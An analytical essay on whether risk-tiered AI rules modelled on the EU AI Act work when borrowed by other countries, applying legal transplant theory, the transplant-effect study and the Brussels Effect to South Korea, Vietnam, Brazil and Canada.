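# Do risk-tiered AI rules work when copied into different legal systems?

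## Risk tiers, legal borrowing and what "working" means

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) sorts AI systems by the harm they might do and sets duties to match. It bans a short list of practices, puts heavy requirements on a longer list of uses it calls high-risk, and leaves most other AI alone. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, according to the law firm Cooley's review of its later amendments, but its duties start on staggered dates. Legislators elsewhere have drawn on the same design. South Korea and Vietnam have enacted laws with similar categories, Brazil's Senate has passed a bill, and Canada's government proposed one that never became law.

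*Risk without borders*, an analysis from the Spanish think tank Real Instituto Elcano, says that EU policymakers intended the Act as a blueprint for other governments, but doubts that it can fill that role in its current form. In *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*, the American law professors Kaminski and Selbst say more bluntly that the Act is "not well-designed to be exported". How far they are right depends partly on the Act and partly on what counts as a successful export.

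### The tiers

A risk tier is a legal category that groups AI systems by the harm they might do and sets the duties that apply. The Act defines risk as the combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. The harms are to health, safety and fundamental rights. Kaminski and Selbst point out that these rights include every right in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, from privacy to free speech.

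A system's tier depends mostly on its purpose and much less on its technology. The Act places few requirements on a language model used to write video game dialogue, but many on the same model when it is used to rank job applicants.

The top tier consists of prohibited practices, of which social scoring is the best known. A city would break the ban if it rated residents on things like unpaid library fines and moved low scorers down the waiting list for housing. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation of July 2026, added bans on systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Those two bans took effect on 2 December 2026, according to AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

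High-risk systems are legal only under certain conditions. An annex to the Act lists high-risk uses, such as ranking job applicants. Other listed uses, according to the law firm Cobalt, include creditworthiness assessment, education, law enforcement and border control. A system can also be high-risk because it is part of a product that EU safety law already covers, such as a medical device or a lift.

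Some systems carry much lighter duties, which concern transparency. A customer-service chatbot must let people know they are dealing with a machine, and anyone who publishes a deepfake must disclose that it is one. Cobalt lists 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties, though the EU gave providers until 2 December to start marking AI-generated content.

All other systems, such as spam filters, are free of these duties, though the Act encourages their makers to sign up to voluntary codes of conduct.

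Accounts differ on the number of tiers. Kaminski and Selbst count three and compare them to a traffic light: red for the bans, yellow for high-risk systems, and green for the rest. Many others count four, treating the transparency duties as a separate tier. The number does not matter much, but the tiers overlap, which makes the traffic light a little misleading, as those who use the comparison admit. For example, a chatbot that interviews and scores job applicants is high-risk, and it must also tell the applicants that it is a chatbot.

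General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, have separate rules. The tiers were designed for systems that one firm builds for a particular purpose and another firm uses, so they are a poor fit for a model that can write a poem or screen a CV. Lawmakers wrote the separate rules after ChatGPT came out during the drafting. Companies that provide such models must give information to the developers who build on them and disclose what data they used for training. Providers of models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk have further duties on risk management and cybersecurity. Products built on a general-purpose model are still subject to the tiers, so a recruitment tool that runs on one is still high-risk.

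### What a high-risk system has to do

The Act divides responsibility mainly between two parties. The provider is the body that puts an AI system on the market, usually its developer, and the deployer is the body that uses it in its work. If a software company sells applicant-ranking software to a supermarket chain, the company is the provider and the supermarket the deployer. Most of the duties fall on the provider:

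- Risk management means identifying the foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reducing them, and repeating the exercise for as long as the system is in use.
- Data quality requires training and test data that are relevant to the purpose and representative enough of the people concerned, with a check for bias.
- Documentation is a technical file, ready before the system goes on sale, that shows how it meets the requirements.
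- Logging is the automatic recording of events while the system runs, so that someone can trace afterwards what happened.
- Human oversight is a duty to let people understand, monitor, override or stop the system.
- Accuracy and security cover how often the system gets things right, how it copes with errors, and how well it resists tampering.

If the supermarket's past hires were nearly all men, the software company would have to look for the resulting bias in its training data and address it. It would also have to build the software so that a store manager can understand a low ranking and overrule it. The supermarket has fewer duties. It must follow the software company's instructions and assign oversight to competent people.

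A system must pass a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the legal requirements, before it can be sold. The provider does this check itself for most of the uses on the list, and an outside body does it in some cases. The EU took the procedure from its product safety law, where it has long applied to toys and lifts.

These duties on high-risk systems do not apply yet. The Portuguese law firm VdA reports that the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products.

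### Borrowing a law

A legal transplant is a rule or body of law that one country, the borrowing country, adopts from another legal system, the source system. Here the source system is the EU. Legislators rarely copy a law whole. They may take the idea of a high-risk tier and write their own list of uses, or keep the list and drop the conformity assessment. They may also borrow from a draft. Canada's government introduced its bill in June 2022, two years before the EU finished the AI Act.

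Similar rules alone don't prove that one government borrowed from another. Governments worried about the same hiring software can write similar rules independently or take them from a third source.

South Korea's law and Canada's failed bill use "high-impact" for roughly the category that the EU calls "high-risk". The two terms may not cover the same systems, so their definitions need to be compared case by case.

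This is where the five stood at the start of December 2026:

| Jurisdiction | Law or bill | Term for the heavily regulated tier | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI Act | High-risk | In force since August 2024; bans and transparency duties apply, high-risk duties start in December 2027 |
| South Korea | AI Basic Act | High-impact | In force since January 2026 |
| Vietnam | Law on Artificial Intelligence | High-risk | In force since March 2026 |
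| Brazil | Bill 2338/2023 | High-risk | Passed the Senate in December 2024; pending in the Chamber of Deputies |
| Canada | Artificial Intelligence and Data Act | High-impact | Died in January 2025, when the parliamentary session ended |

Brazil's entry is the one most likely to change. The bill had no voting date in August, according to *Without A Legal Framework, ANPD And Sectoral Regulators Advance AI Regulation* (2026), a bulletin from the Brazilian law firm TozziniFreire. On 1 October the Senate's news service, Senado Notícias, reported that the bill was under discussion in the Chamber with 37 other proposals attached (*Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada*, 2026). It was still there in early November (Caldero, *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright*, 2026).

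The timing is unusual for legal borrowing, because South Korea's and Vietnam's laws both came into force well before the EU's high-risk duties, which are still a year away. Other countries can borrow the design of this central tier, but they cannot yet learn from the EU how it performs in practice.

### Four meanings of "work"

Someone who says a borrowed AI law works could mean that the legislature enacted it, that its terms cover the same systems as the original, that firms and agencies change what they do because of it, or that harm falls. These claims get harder to establish in roughly that order, and one can be true of a law when the next is false.

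Enactment is easy to check. Canada's bill was not enacted, and Brazil's has not yet passed. But some of the practices such a law is meant to produce can develop without it, as they have in Brazil. The Federal Council of Medicine, a professional regulator, has issued binding rules on AI, due to take effect on 26 August 2026, that give physicians the final say over diagnosis and treatment. This closely resembles human oversight. Brazil's data protection authority has also been supervising three companies' AI systems in a regulatory sandbox, a scheme for testing products under a regulator's supervision. TozziniFreire describes both as responses to the lack of a general AI law. If Congress passes the bill, some of the conduct it seems to produce will therefore predate it.

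Testing coverage means classifying the same system under both laws, for example by checking whether the applicant-ranking software is high-risk in the EU and also falls into the strictest legal tier in the borrowing country. Laws with different wording can cover the same systems, and a law that copies the EU's wording can cover fewer if the borrowing country adds a threshold, exempts small firms, or leaves a ministry to write the list later.

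A country that copies the Act's coverage exactly may still protect people less than the EU does, because the Act was written to work alongside other EU laws. It leaves scams and cyberattacks largely to existing criminal law, and Real Instituto Elcano thinks it unlikely that other countries will want to import "the EU's entire regulatory ecosystem". The Act also gives individuals no right of redress and, as Kaminski and Selbst explain, defers to other laws for that. A country could therefore copy the entry on recruitment word for word and still leave a wrongly rejected applicant without a remedy if its other laws didn't provide one.

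Most of the interesting evidence should come from conduct, though conduct is harder to interpret than it looks. Good evidence from firms would be a provider retraining a biased model, withdrawing a product or adding an override that people use. A new technical file is weaker evidence, since a company can write one without changing the software. Similarly, if the store manager approves every ranking without looking, the supermarket has complied with the human oversight rule on paper, but nothing has changed for the applicants. On the government's side, the evidence to look for is enforcement capacity, meaning the powers, staff, money, expertise and independence that a regulator needs to find and correct breaches. Even when a product does change, the borrowing country's law may not be the cause, because a multinational may have changed it for the European market and sold the same version everywhere.

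Most people care about whether harm falls, which is by far the hardest of the four to test. Testing it requires a baseline, and mostly there isn't one. When the European Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it conceded that robust evidence of harm from AI was scarce because there was too little data and too few ways to monitor the harm. Nobody has a reliable count of how many people hiring software wrongly rejects, for example, so nobody could say with much confidence that the number had dropped. If it did drop, the reason might be better models, or it might be that firms had stopped selling the software. It isn't obvious that the EU would call the second outcome a success, because the Act's first article includes the functioning of the EU's internal market and the uptake of AI among its aims, alongside the protection of health, safety and fundamental rights.

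## What transplant theory predicts and how to test it

Comparative lawyers have argued since the 1970s about why some borrowed laws take hold and others don't. Legal transplants in general became a major topic only then, as Graziadei notes in a history of the debate, although countries had borrowed laws long before. Most of continental Europe took over Roman law, for example, and Turkey copied the Swiss civil code in the 1920s. The four scholars who matter most here wrote about contracts, marriage, juries and strikes. Their disagreement bears on AI rules because it concerns whether a rule can work without the courts, agencies and interest groups that surrounded it at home.

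### Rules and their surroundings

The legal historian Watson (1993) argued in *Legal Transplants*, first published in 1974, that lawmakers take most of a society's laws from elsewhere, and that these rules continue to operate in places with quite different economies and politics. For example, Roman rules written for a slave-owning empire went into the civil codes of nineteenth-century Europe, and versions of those codes then went to Latin America and Japan.

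*Legal Irritants* (Teubner, 1998) summarises Watson's explanation of why lawmakers borrow foreign rules. Lawyers have to argue from authority, so they would rather take a rule from a respected foreign system than make one up. Laziness is another reason, and Watson wrote that borrowing saves lawmakers from thinking.

The historical record strongly supports Watson's claim that legal borrowing is common. It gives much weaker evidence that the borrowed rules did any good, and Watson accepted that a borrowed law may not serve the society that takes it. The AI Act is also a difficult case for his theory because it is mostly public law, giving authorities powers over firms. Teubner cites William Ewald's research on the American Revolution, which found that private law, the law between individuals, behaved roughly as Watson would expect, while politics remade public law. Watson's best reply would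 be that much of the Act is technical product regulation, and that technical rules have always transferred well between countries.

Otto Kahn-Freund, a labour lawyer and former professor of comparative law at Oxford, agreed about technical rules but disagreed about much else. His *On Uses and Misuses of Comparative Law* (1974) compares two kinds of transfer. A mechanic can move a carburettor between two cars of the same model without worrying about rejection, but a surgeon transplanting a kidney has to consider whether the body will reject it. Laws fall between the two. International rules on a shipowner's liability are close to the carburettor, and rules on who gets to make decisions are close to the kidney.

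Where a law falls between these two ends depends on what ties it to its country. In the eighteenth century Montesquieu listed climate, religion, trade and customs among these ties. Kahn-Freund thought most of them had faded among industrial countries and that politics had taken their place. On this view, a legislator should ask how far a foreign rule exists because of a distribution of power that the legislator's own country doesn't share. The relevant differences are between democracies and dictatorships, between presidential and parliamentary government, and in the influence of organised groups such as unions, business associations and churches.

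Divorce law is hard to explain if culture matters most in legal transplants. Few subjects are closer to custom and religion, yet England copied even details of its reform from Australia and New Zealand. Ireland kept its constitutional ban on divorce, which Kahn-Freund attributed to the political power of the Catholic hierarchy. Court procedure divides power among judges and lawyers, even though it seems technical. Liberals in France and Germany imported the English jury in the nineteenth century, but the legal profession hated it, and both countries later replaced it with panels on which judges and lay people sit together.

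Kahn-Freund's main example was Britain's Industrial Relations Act of 1971, which took most of its rules on unions from the United States. American law treated collective agreements as contracts, which made sense for formal documents written plant by plant. But British agreements were stages in continuous bargaining and rested heavily on unwritten custom. American law also let a regulatory commission decide which union an employer had to recognise. The Act gave that decision to a court, but Kahn-Freund considered it a policy decision for which a British government should answer to Parliament. The Act may have taken the registration of unions from Australia. Australian unions had to register to take full part in arbitration, but Britain had no compulsory arbitration, so its unions had much less reason to register.

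Kahn-Freund expected these parts to fail, and expected the Act's protection for individual workers against unfair dismissal, a diluted version of German law, to transfer more easily. Parliament repealed the Act later in 1974 but kept the protection against unfair dismissal. Few results in this field are as clear, although Kahn-Freund was speaking when the Act was two years old and its problems were already visible. But governments in the 1980s introduced compulsory strike ballots and curbs on the closed shop (workplaces that employ only union members), and these lasted. By then the unions had lost much of their power. The episode therefore supports the claim that power matters, but not Kahn-Freund's flat statement that nobody can imitate rules on strikes and the closed shop.

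Power is too easy to blame after a law fails, because any failed law has opponents and a historian can always name one of them as the cause. To test the idea on an AI law, researchers would have to say beforehand which group stands to lose from which clause.

Some evidence also counts against cultural explanations. *The Viability of Transplanted Law* (1997), a study of a foreign investment code in Kazakhstan, found that the country accepted the code even though it neither came from the local culture nor fitted it. This is less of a problem for Kahn-Freund, who thought that obstacles to borrowing were weakest in trade-related law.

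### Whether meaning travels

Both of these accounts assume that a rule stays the same when another country copies it. *The Impossibility of 'Legal Transplants'* (Legrand, 1997) argues instead that only the words move. On this view, a rule consists partly of its meaning, so judges and officials in the borrowing country, who read the words through their own training, habits and assumptions, end up applying a different rule. Teubner quotes Legrand's conclusion that meaning "does not survive the journey from one legal culture to another".

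A British case that Kahn-Freund mentions in passing is weaker evidence for this than it first appears, because British and American courts, despite their different traditions, gave much the same answer. Britain's race relations legislation took the idea of discrimination by "national origin" from the American Civil Rights Act of 1964. In a case about a London council that kept a Polish citizen off its housing list, the House of Lords held that the phrase did not cover discrimination by nationality. Kahn-Freund read the case as a reminder that the words may mean something quite different in a country built on immigration. But in 1973 the US Supreme Court held in *Espinoza v. Farah Manufacturing* that the American phrase did not cover citizenship either.

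Watson replied to Legrand that they were using the word "transplant" in different senses. If someone buys a tomato seedling and plants it at home, in different soil and light, it may flourish or wither. According to Watson, Legrand would say that no transplanting had taken place, because the plant's surroundings had changed. Watson had never claimed that a rule stays the same after it moves.

If Legrand's strong claim is right, all legal transplants are impossible, so we can't use the theory to distinguish good ones from bad ones. Teubner also complains that Legrand offers little detailed evidence and doesn't explain the many transfers between Western countries that went quickly and smoothly. The weaker version of the claim, that two laws with matching text may not cover the same AI systems, is hard to dispute and quite useful.

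Teubner, a legal sociologist, thought an imported rule acts as an irritant, and that "transplant" and "rejection" were both the wrong metaphors. The rule sets off changes in the law around it, and sometimes in the economy or profession it regulates, and those changes alter the rule in turn. The extent of the changes depends on how tightly the rule is connected to some part of society. A loosely connected rule transfers fairly easily, though local lawyers still reinterpret it, while a tightly connected one has to fit both the local legal system and, say, the way local firms do business.

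The example is good faith in contracts. A European directive on consumer contracts required Britain to adopt a test under which a term is unfair if, "contrary to the requirement of good faith", it seriously unbalances the parties' rights. English judges had until then called the idea unworkable. German courts, by contrast, had built an elaborate body of law on it, which they used to add duties to contracts (to inform, protect and cooperate), stop people from abusing their rights, and rewrite contracts when circumstances changed drastically.

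Teubner argued that the German version of good faith depended on the German economy. Firms there had long relationships with their banks, suppliers and workers, and business associations coordinated whole industries. Good faith helped to police that cooperation. British firms faced short-term finance and strong pressure to compete, and their associations were weak, so duties to cooperate would have had little existing cooperation to govern. Teubner expected British courts to turn good faith into a limit on what powerful firms could do to weaker parties. The two countries already treated standard terms differently. In a 1983 case about defective seed, the House of Lords treated the whole seed trade's use of a clause limiting liability as a reason against enforcing it. Under German good faith rules, it makes no difference whether one firm or a trade association wrote the terms. Teubner therefore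 expected a directive meant to unify European contract law to produce new differences.

Well over a decade after the directive, a Law Society brochure still presented the absence of any general duty of good faith as a strength of English law, although duties of good faith had spread in particular kinds of contract. Teubner had predicted a piecemeal result like this, but it would also fit a simpler explanation, that English lawyers had limited the effect of an unwelcome rule. The theory accommodates rather too many outcomes. It allows for rejection, disruption and mutual change, and rules out only a tightly connected rule that takes hold unchanged. Its defenders can fairly reply that Teubner specified the direction of change in advance, and anyone who applies the theory to AI law should do the same.

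### The transplant effect

These arguments rest on selected cases. In *Economic Development, Legality, and the Transplant Effect*, Berkowitz, Pistor and Richard (2001) tried to test a similar idea across 49 countries, namely that the way a country received its legal system predicts how well its legal institutions work today.

Berkowitz and colleagues were partly answering a rival theory, which links economic outcomes to the historical origin of a country's law, such as English common law or French civil law. La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer summarise this research in *The Economic Consequences of Legal Origins*. Some readers of this research had concluded that poor countries should import the common law. Berkowitz and colleagues used the same 49 countries as earlier work in that tradition and added a variable for how the law arrived in each country.

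They treated ten countries, including France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States, as origins, meaning that their legal systems had developed largely at home. The other 39 were transplants. A transplant counted as receptive if it met at least one of two conditions:

- Adaptation meant that the country had changed the foreign law to suit local conditions, or had at least made an informed choice between alternatives. Japan qualified because its reformers studied both French and German law and left room for local custom.
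- Familiarity meant that the people who would live under the law already knew its basic principles. Australia qualified because English settlers had brought English law with them.

Eleven countries passed and 28 did not. The outcome was an index of "legality", a weighted sum of survey scores from 1980 to 1995 for the efficiency of the courts, the rule of law, the absence of corruption, and the risks that a government would seize property or break contracts. In the sample it ran from 8.5 to 21.9, with a standard deviation of 4.3. After dropping the variables that made no significant difference, they arrived at this equation:

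legality = 16.7 − 3.0 × (unreceptive transplant) − 2.1 × (French legal family) + 4.3 × (OECD member)

Each term in brackets is 1 if the description fits the country and 0 if it doesn't. The OECD's members are mostly rich countries. An unreceptive transplant scored about 3 points lower than an otherwise similar country, or 70% of a standard deviation. The standard error is close to 1, so the real difference could plausibly be anything from 1 to 5 points. The three variables account for 74% of the variation in legality. Receptive transplants did not differ detectably from origins, but there were only eleven receptive transplants, so a modest difference would have been easy to miss.

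A second equation relates legality to income. How a country received its law had no direct effect on income per head but a large indirect effect through legality. Colombia, an unreceptive transplant, had an income of $1,400 per head in 1994. The model estimates that a receptive transplant in Colombia's position would have had about $3,785. The legality result held when the researchers reclassified Mexico, Portugal and Spain as half receptive, and again when they switched to survey data from 1997–98.

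This data labels Canada receptive and Brazil and South Korea unreceptive, yet Canada is the one whose AI bill died. Vietnam isn't in the sample. The labels describe how countries received whole legal systems a century or two ago. South Korea's dates from Japanese colonial rule, when Japan imposed its own codes, and Brazil's from 1808 to 1865. The labels are therefore weak evidence about a single regulatory statute that an elected legislature debated for years.

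Even on its own subject, the study's evidence is weaker than its equation suggests. The receptive group consists of four countries in western Europe, three British settler colonies, Argentina, Chile, Israel and Japan. Only four of the 28 unreceptive countries belonged to the OECD at the start of 1994, compared with 18 of the other 21. The researchers controlled for OECD membership, but with so little overlap the adjustment depends on a handful of countries. They had no separate control for colonial rule, which did a lot of harm besides importing unfamiliar codes. They also decided themselves which countries to label receptive, knowing how the countries had turned out. To their credit, some labels count against the theory. They classed Singapore and Hong Kong as unreceptive, though both have well-regarded courts.

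Morin and Gold (2014) studied more modern regulation in *An Integrated Model of Legal Transplantation*, which examines why developing countries adopt intellectual property rules that go against their interests. They argue that coercion tends to start the process and then fades as other mechanisms, such as socialisation, take over. This explains why countries adopt rules, but not whether the rules work once adopted.

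The transplant-effect study is most useful for its explanation of how laws come to work in practice. People use a law when they understand it and it meets their needs. They then want courts and agencies that can apply it, and judges and lawyers get better at it with practice. If nobody invokes a law, its regulator has no cases to learn from. An AI law could fail this way even if it is very well drafted.

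### Form without function

Berkowitz and colleagues mention in passing that Russia imported the most sophisticated company law in the former Soviet region, while Russian firms kept violating shareholders' rights. Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews (2012), in *Looking Like a State*, call this pattern isomorphic mimicry. A government adopts the outward form of institutions that work elsewhere, and the form hides that its own institutions don't do the same job. The term compares these governments to animals that protect themselves by looking like a more dangerous species.

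Mimicry persists because it brings money and legitimacy. A foreign ministry or a lender can read a statute and an organisation chart from a distance, but it can't easily see whether an inspector ever opens a file. Devpolicy's *Confronting capability traps* quotes the three researchers on why donors prefer to measure success by money spent or reforms undertaken. UNU-WIDER's *The Development Process* adds that conditions attached to aid can encourage imitation and discourage experiment. In *Escaping Capability Traps Through Problem Driven Iterative Adaptation (PDIA)*, the same researchers argue that when money and legitimacy arrive without better performance, the pressure to improve weakens. An AI law could earn similar credit from trading partners and investors on the day it passes, long before anyone could know whether it works.

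Governments that sincerely try to make the rules work can also fail. Pritchett and colleagues describe "premature load bearing", in which outsiders and reformers expect far too much of a new institution and so undermine the learning and political support it needs. A new AI regulator that had to supervise hiring, credit, medicine and policing in its first year would clearly be at risk of this.

Public budgeting provides some evidence of mimicry. Andrews surveyed financial reforms in 31 African governments and found that nearly all were pursuing the same fashionable techniques, often at the same time. Rich countries differ a good deal in whether and how they use these techniques. ODI's *Of institutions and butterflies* (2013) accepts that no sound analysis of what each country needed could have produced such uniformity. Likewise, if countries with very different economies all listed the same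 high-risk AI uses as the EU, it would be hard to believe that each had studied its own risks.

But that note also asks whether copying is necessarily bad, and an earlier piece, Public Finance Focus' *Development* (2012), argues that condemning all mimicry means rejecting the useful kind too. This seems right, because even a law passed for show gives judges, journalists and opposition politicians something to hold the government to. Every regulator also starts as an organisation chart, so a serious one may look just like a fake in its first year. An empty case list is therefore weak evidence of mimicry until the regulator has had a budget and a couple of years to use it.

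### Predictions for risk-tiered AI rules

Nobody in this debate made predictions about AI law, so the predictions below are extrapolations. They concern a country that has borrowed the EU's high-risk tier and had a few years to apply it.

| Argument | What to expect | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Watson | The tier works wherever the drafting is competent, whatever the country's politics | Equally careful copies do well in some countries and badly in others |
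| Kahn-Freund | Technical duties such as logging transfer; clauses on who classifies, inspects and sues stall or change | Those clauses transfer intact between countries with very different distributions of power |
| Legrand | Officials read the same words differently and so cover different systems | Officials in both places classify the same systems alike, for the same reasons |
| Teubner | The tier changes, and so do the agencies and industries around it | The tier settles in unaltered despite close ties to local industry |
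| Berkowitz and colleagues | People use the law more where legislators adapted it or its concepts were already familiar | Use of the law has no relation to adaptation or familiarity |
| Pritchett and colleagues | Statute, agency and strategy appear quickly; inspections and corrections don't follow | A plain-looking agency regularly finds and corrects breaches |

Several of these explanations can be true of the same law. Pritchett and colleagues would expect to see an agency that never inspects anyone, but so would Kahn-Freund if the regulated firms had enough influence over the agency's budget. To tell the explanations apart, an observer needs to know why the agency doesn't inspect.

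Changes to the text are even more ambiguous. Berkowitz and colleagues see them as a good sign, as evidence that legislators thought about local conditions. But Britain also changed the foreign rules on unfair dismissal that it borrowed, and as a result a court could award a dismissed worker money but could not order the employer to take the worker back. Kahn-Freund thought this unfortunate and blamed an old English legal doctrine.

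Until the EU's own high-risk duties start, the useful evidence comes from legal texts, institutions and early use. Firms that sell only in the borrowing country are better test cases, since a multinational may be following EU rules everywhere (the de facto Brussels Effect).

Kahn-Freund's argument is probably the most useful of the six for this purpose. Its predictions differ between clauses of the same law, and an observer can check most of these predictions without waiting for statistics on harm.

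### What to look for

The checklist has four questions. The applicant-ranking software from the previous section is a convenient test case for all of them.

1. Who decides the category? Find out which body can add a use to the high-risk list or remove one, and whether it needs the legislature's consent. Then find out who classifies an individual product. If the software company does it alone, look for anyone who can overrule the company, and for a case in which they did. A published decision on a real product is much better evidence than a definition, because it shows how officials read the words.

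2. Who checks? A country that copies the EU's reliance on self-assessment depends heavily on someone looking later. Look for a named agency with the enforcement capacity to do that, and then for what it has done: files requested, inspections made, products changed. It also matters who appoints the agency's head and whether the agency has ever acted against another part of the government.

3. Who can complain? A rejected applicant first has to know that software did the ranking. The next step is a body that must answer, within some fixed time, and can order a remedy. As in the EU, the remedy may lie in labour, consumer or data protection law instead of the AI law. The number of complaints is informative too, though a low number could mean either that the software works well or that nobody has heard of the law.

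4. Who adapted the text? Compare the borrowed law with the EU version clause by clause and trace each change to whoever asked for it, through hearings, consultations and earlier drafts. A change that a labour court requested so that it could hear cases under its own procedure suggests some thought about fit. One that an industry association requested, and that only removes a duty, suggests dilution. The number of changes says little by itself. When Colombia copied Spain's commercial code in the nineteenth century, its legislators dropped the rule that a new corporation needed state approval. Berkowitz and colleagues still treat this as nearly blind copying, because the legislative records give no reason for the change.

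## How EU digital rules spread and how copies of its data law have fared

It only makes sense to trace the changes in a borrowed AI law if the law came from the EU, and that is hard to establish. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) forecast in detail how far the AI Act would spread, but they concede that it is difficult to distinguish governments that follow the EU from those that are simply responding to the same problem.

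### Was the law copied?

Publication dates limit which texts a bill's drafters could have copied. The European Commission published its proposal for the AI Act in April 2021. Canada's bill came fourteen months later, so its drafters could have used the proposal but not the final Act. In Brazil, a deputy introduced an AI bill in February 2020, before the EU's proposal, drawing on principles the OECD had adopted in May 2019. The bill now in Brazil's Chamber of Deputies is later than all three texts, so a clause in it could come from the EU's proposal, the older Brazilian bill or the OECD's principles.

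Wording is better evidence of EU influence, but only if it is distinctive, and the definition of AI usually isn't. The Commission's 2021 proposal defined AI partly through a list of techniques. *The Brussels Side-Effect* (Almada and Radu, 2024) points out that the EU later dropped this list to match international definitions, notably the OECD's. Both definitions now describe a machine-based system that produces outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions, so a national law with those words may have taken them from either. A similar list of techniques would be a stronger sign of EU influence, because it would point to the 2021 proposal.

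Terms that the EU coined are even stronger evidence of copying. Turkey's draft amendment to its competition law uses "gatekeeper" and "core platform service", according to *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South*, a report from ITIF, an American technology think tank. Both terms are central to the EU's Digital Markets Act, a 2022 law on large online platforms, and Turkish drafters are unlikely to have arrived at both independently. In an AI law, the equivalent would be the EU's list of high-risk uses with the same groupings, or its division of duties between providers and deployers.

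Drafting records can also show whether lawmakers knew what they were copying. An Indian government committee reviewed the Digital Markets Act, along with British and German rules, before it proposed a similar bill. That shows the drafters knew the EU's law and compared it with alternatives, which is close to what Berkowitz and colleagues meant by an informed choice.

The EU also gets credit for ideas it inherited. Many countries adopted data protection rules resembling the EU's 1995 directive, but some scholars attribute this to Convention 108, an older treaty that had influenced the directive. The treaty came from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation that is separate from the EU and has more members. Siegmann and Anderljung raise a similar doubt about rules that require chatbots to identify themselves, because California had such a law before the Commission proposed one.

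### The Brussels Effect

Bradford (2012), in *The Brussels Effect*, gave a name to the spread of EU rules through markets. A firm that sells in the EU has to follow EU rules there. If it then follows them everywhere, because one product is cheaper to make than two, the rules have spread without a treaty and without any foreign legislature's consent. This is the de facto Brussels Effect. Bradford (2014), in *Exporting Standards*, sets out the conditions for it:

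- The market must be large enough that firms would rather comply than leave.
- The regulator must have the capacity to write workable rules and to punish firms that break them.
- The rules must be stricter than those elsewhere. Otherwise firms would build to some other country's standard.
- The target must be inelastic, meaning that it can't easily move away. Investors can shift capital out of a strict jurisdiction, but European consumers mostly stay in Europe.
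- The product or conduct must be non-divisible, meaning that it is illegal, technically difficult or too expensive for a firm to keep different standards in different markets.

Software makes the last condition the doubtful one. Siegmann and Anderljung express a similar idea as an inequality. A firm that already has a compliant version for the EU will sell the same version elsewhere if

R₁ − V₁ > R₂ − V₂ − F − D

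R₁ is the revenue that the compliant version would earn outside the EU, and V₁ is the running cost of compliance there. R₂ and V₂ are the same quantities for a non-compliant version. F is the fixed cost of meeting other countries' rules, and D is the cost of maintaining two versions. The cost of developing the compliant version doesn't appear because the firm has already paid it to stay in the EU. F appears only on the right-hand side because Siegmann and Anderljung assume, for simplicity, that a product that meets EU rules also meets every other country's rules.

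Suppose the maker of the applicant-ranking software would earn 100 abroad from the compliant version and spend 8 on compliance, leaving 92. A version without the EU features would earn 102, but it would have running costs of 1, fixed costs of 2 and a cost of 10 for maintaining a second version, leaving 89. The company therefore sells the compliant version everywhere. If maintaining a second version costs only 3, the non-compliant version leaves 96, and the company sells that one abroad instead. The EU's rules are the same in both cases, so whether people outside Europe benefit from them depends on the engineering cost of keeping two versions.

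The de jure Brussels Effect is Bradford's term for foreign legislators adopting the EU's rules. In this account, exporters that have already paid to comply lobby their own governments for the same rules, so that competitors who sell only at home have to pay too. Bradford argues that because firms adjust before legislators act, the problem of implementing the copied law is solved from the outset.

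The evidence for the lobbying route is thin. Siegmann and Anderljung found it demonstrated for only one EU regulation, a scheme for environmental management and auditing. They describe three other routes: a government may copy a text because it expects the text to serve its own aims, the EU may promote its rules in international bodies, or the EU may attach conditions to trade. None of these requires local firms to have complied with the rules beforehand.

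### Forecasts for the AI Act

Siegmann and Anderljung based their forecast of August 2022 on the Commission's proposal.

| Part of the proposed Act | Would firms apply it outside the EU? | Would governments copy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on manipulation | Perhaps, if it covered recommendation algorithms | Unclear |
| Bans on social scoring and on live biometric identification by police | Probably not, since they mainly bind governments | Unclear |
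| High-risk products, such as medical devices, toys and machinery | Likely, where the requirements are new | Possibly, and this could be the Act's most important effect |
| High-risk worker management, including hiring | Plausible | As for products |
| High-risk biometric identification and legal technology | Perhaps | As for products |
| High-risk uses that are mostly regional or governmental, such as credit scoring, education and policing | Probably not | As for products |
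| General-purpose models | Likely for some | As for products |
| Transparency duties | Likely for some | Unclear, and California may deserve the credit |

Brookings' *The limited global impact of the EU AI Act* summarises a narrower forecast by the policy researcher Alex Engler, also from 2022. He agrees about physical products, because a manufacturer doesn't want two production lines, but he divides hiring systems into two kinds. LinkedIn runs a single worldwide network, so changing its job recommendations for the EU would probably change them for everyone. Software that scores CVs for a single employer, like the supermarket's applicant-ranking software, uses local data and isn't part of a worldwide network, so its developer can fairly cheaply write different code for different countries. On Engler's reasoning, a borrowing country that wants such software to change will have to enforce its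 own law.

Nobody can yet check most of the middle column of the table, because the EU's high-risk duties haven't started. Legislators in South Korea and Vietnam have already acted, which reverses Bradford's order, in which firms adapt to EU rules before other governments copy them. Regulators in both countries therefore can't count on firms having already adapted, and they still face the implementation problem that Bradford thought was solved.

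The forecast about governments looks half right. The high-risk tier has spread further than the bans, much as Siegmann and Anderljung expected. They also thought the conformity assessment might become the international gold standard, but South Korea adopted the high-risk category without the assessment that accompanies it in the EU. An article by CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic relations, reports that developers of high-impact systems in South Korea file a risk review with a ministry and can choose whether to seek outside certification.

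More broadly, CEPA finds that few countries are imitating the Act. It lists Canada and Brazil as the only countries drafting similar frameworks, Peru as an early adopter, and Britain, Australia, New Zealand, Switzerland, Singapore and Japan as preferring lighter rules. Norway is incorporating the Act into its own law, but it is a close partner inside the EU's single market, so it is a poor example of a country freely choosing to do so.

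CEPA's count wrongly includes Canada's bill, which has died, and omits Vietnam's law, which came later. The total also depends heavily on what counts as imitation. CEPA contrasts South Korea with the EU because the Korean law has no mandatory third-party audit and no large fines, while other writers count it as an imitation because it has risk tiers. Almada (2025), in *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?*, adds Colorado, whose 2024 law US lawyers have described as influenced by the EU.

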